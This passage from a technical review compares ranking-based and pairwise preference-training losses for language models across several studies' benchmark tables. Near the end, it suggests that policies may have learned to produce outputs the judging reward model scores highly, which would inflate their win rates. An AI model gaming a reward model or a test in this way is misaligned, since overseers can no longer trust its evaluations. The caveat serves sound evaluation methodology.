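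The results also depended on the judge. When GPT-5-mini judged the Llama models' Arena-Hard answers, Mallows-RMJ trained on pairs had the highest win rate, at 27.4%. DPO won 25.9%, Mallows-RMJ with the top two won 25.8%, and the two Plackett–Luce versions won 25.1% and 24.9%. On Gemma, with the same judge, Mallows-RMJ with the top two won 51.0% and DPO won 49.4%, with overlapping intervals.

### List size against ranking length

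A longer list need not come with a longer ranking, and Tang and Feng varied both for the Mallows-RMJ loss on Llama.

| Responses in the list | Places ranked | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 40.3% | 50.5% | 36.3% |
| 3 | 2 (full ranking) | 39.6% | 49.7% | 36.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |
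| 5 | 3 | 41.1% | 52.6% | 37.7% |
| 5 | 4 (full ranking) | 39.9% | 51.1% | 37.4% |

Ranking all five responses did no better on the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate than identifying only the best one. Tang and Feng conclude that a moderately short ranking works best, but on two of the three measures the differences between ranking lengths are close to the margin of error. The length-controlled figures vary by more than their standard errors, though a second training run might differ by as much. The table does show that ranking the lower places added little. It also added little to the training time, which was about 3.5 hours for any ranking of five responses.

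Haldar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on rankings of different lengths. With both Plackett–Luce and the total-variation version of f-RPO, models trained on longer rankings recovered the correct order better and identified the best response more often.

Their data suited long rankings unusually well. To avoid near-ties, they kept only lists in which neighbouring responses differed in reward by at least 0.5, which removed about 40% of the complete lists. Tang and Feng used no such filter and took all five responses from the same model, so the order of their lower-ranked responses was probably much less certain.

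### Comparisons with the same pairs in every update

Training DPO on only one pair from each ranking discards information, so giving it every pair is a fairer test of the ranking loss. Haldar and colleagues did this in their five-seed runs, using 160 pairs per update for both methods. The table shows the average rank correlation between each policy's scores and the correct order.

| Loss | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
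|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| Plackett–Luce | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

Plackett–Luce beat DPO on all three models, but never by more than 0.014. The difference was about six times its standard error on the smallest and largest models, and less than its standard error on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. These small gains fit the earlier efficiency calculation, in which splitting rankings of five into pairs requires only about 9% more rankings for the same precision.

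The two versions of f-RPO improved on Plackett–Luce by much more than Plackett–Luce improved on DPO, so the choice of ranking loss mattered more than the step from pairs to rankings. But all methods used β = 0.1 and the same learning rate. Since the best β differs between losses, tuning each method separately might have narrowed the gaps.

A better overall ranking did not always mean picking the best response more often. On the 7-billion-parameter model, total variation had the highest rank correlation but identified the best response 28.4% of the time, compared with 29.3% for the untrained model and 30.5% for Plackett–Luce. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time.

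Haldar and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini compare the answers of trained models with those of the same model before training.

| Loss | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce | 56.5% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |
| Mallows-RMJ | 58.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |

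Again, the choice of ranking loss made a large difference. But the comparison does not include ordinary DPO, so it does not show whether training on rankings produces better answers than training on pairs. It also does not control for length, although the judge was instructed not to prefer an answer merely for being longer. The starting models had no instruction tuning, so a model could gain a lot just by learning to answer in the expected style.

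*LiPO* made a similar comparison in 2024, using T5 models that are now several generations old. A fine-tuned policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and the pairwise methods trained on every pair of these responses. The table shows how often the trained model's output beat the reference text in the fine-tuning data, first according to the reward model that labelled the training data and then according to PaLM 2, a separate language model.

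| Model and loss | Reddit summaries, reward model | Reddit summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770M, DPO on all pairs | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| 770M, Plackett–Luce | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| 770M, LiPO-λ | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |
| 11B, DPO on all pairs | 96.2% | 82.4% | 97.5% | 68.8% |
| 11B, Plackett–Luce | 96.0% | 82.0% | 97.3% | 68.8% |
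| 11B, LiPO-λ | 97.3% | 83.8% | 98.3% | 69.8% |

Plackett–Luce never clearly beat DPO applied to all pairs. LiPO-λ, which weights pairs by their effect on a ranking metric, came first every time, but its lead was clear in the independent judge's evaluation only for the smaller model on dialogue. In the other three cases, the 95% intervals overlap.

The same study varied the number of responses on the summarisation task. DPO, Plackett–Luce and LiPO-λ all improved when lists grew beyond two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving steadily as they grew further. DPO's improvement shows that extra responses can help without a listwise loss, as long as training uses the pairs they form.

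Blume and colleagues used a much weaker pairwise baseline in their video-captioning experiments. Their DPO runs used only the top two captions of each chain, which differ by a single error, rather than the best and worst. They trained PerceptionLM-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the models' new captions from 1 to 10 for relevance, descriptiveness, order of events and fluency. Plackett–Luce beat DPO on all 16 scores across two datasets, by 0.02 to 0.15 points.

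MPO is a better control because it also used the whole chain, but not the order of the flawed captions. Plackett–Luce beat MPO on 15 of the 16 scores and tied on the other. The order therefore seems to help when it is certain, but very little on a ten-point scale.

### Equal prompts, unequal work

In most of these experiments, pairwise and group training use the same prompts, but group training uses more responses. Leng and colleagues' group losses use 16 responses per prompt and DPO uses two, with the same number of updates. Tang and Feng's group losses use five, and training takes more than twice as long as with DPO. A pairwise run could use that extra time to make more passes over the prompts, drawing new pairs from the same groups. Random pairs might then do as well as the all-pairs loss, since averaging over all pairs mainly reduces the noise from drawing only one pair.

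The number of responses that must be judged depends on how the pair is chosen. Finding the best and worst of 16 responses requires judging all 16, so best–worst DPO needs as many judgments as the group losses. A random pair needs only two, unless the dataset builder sorts the whole group first. The same 16 judgments could therefore cover one prompt with 16 responses or eight prompts with two each. The experiments above keep the number of prompts fixed, so they do not compare these options.

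In Tang and Feng's test of sample efficiency on AlpacaEval, Mallows-RMJ with the top two responses matched DPO's final result after about 40% of the training data. It needed about 60% fewer prompts, but it uses five responses per prompt where DPO uses two, so both methods trained on about 128,000 responses to reach that result. The training time was also nearly the same, at roughly 1.4 hours compared with 1.5.

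Collecting the data would still have been cheaper, because DPO's best–worst pairs also came from lists of five. But the saving may have little to do with rankings. Mallows-RMJ trained on pairs finished 8.5 points ahead of DPO on the ordinary win rate, so it may also have passed DPO early, but Tang and Feng show the training curve only for the top-two version. That curve also comes from checkpoints of a single run, which is not the same as training separately on smaller datasets.

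In theory, longer lists make better use of a judge's reading time. If judges follow the Plackett–Luce model and the responses are nearly equal in quality, ranking four responses gives 1.9 times as much information about the reward as judging two separate pairs, and ranking eight gives 2.6 times as much as judging four pairs. The judge reads the same number of responses either way. The calculation assumes that people rank longer lists as carefully as they judge pairs. It also ignores the benefit of covering more prompts with separate pairs, which could matter a great deal when a policy has to handle many kinds of request.

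### Labels and tests from the same reward model

Leng and colleagues, Tang and Feng, and Haldar and colleagues all used training data labelled by Skywork-Reward-V2 models. If these models share a bias, such as favouring a particular style, all three sets of results could reflect it. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among experiments with unrelated labels.

The risk is greatest when the same reward model is also used to evaluate the results. Haldar and colleagues' rank correlations measure how well a policy reproduces the reward model's order, so a policy that learned the reward model's mistakes would score higher. *LiPO* used one reward model to label the data, select the checkpoint and provide one of the two automatic evaluations. For the models in the table above, the reward model's win rates were 14 to 47 points higher than PaLM 2's for the same outputs.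 Part of that difference may be because PaLM 2 is a stricter judge, but it is also consistent with the policies having learned to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Leng and colleagues' tests are less vulnerable to judge bias because most of them check answers against known solutions or run the model's code. Tang and Feng also used separate models as judges, but the change from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5-mini shows that a separate judge doesn't eliminate the problem.

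*LiPO* also reports a human evaluation in which raters compared outputs from the three methods side by side. For summaries, they chose LiPO-λ's as the best 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and Plackett–Luce's 16%, with the rest tied. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. The raters agreed with the automatic judges that LiPO-λ was ahead and the other two were about equal.

All of those outputs came from policies trained on a reward model's rankings. *LiPO* separately tested training on human rankings, using about 2,600 prompts from the OpenAssistant dataset with three ranked responses each. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the win rates were 27.1% for LiPO-λ, 25.5% for DPO on all pairs and 23.5% for Plackett–Luce. On 155 test prompts, those rates amount to about 42, 39.5 and 36.5 wins, so the differences could easily be due to chance.
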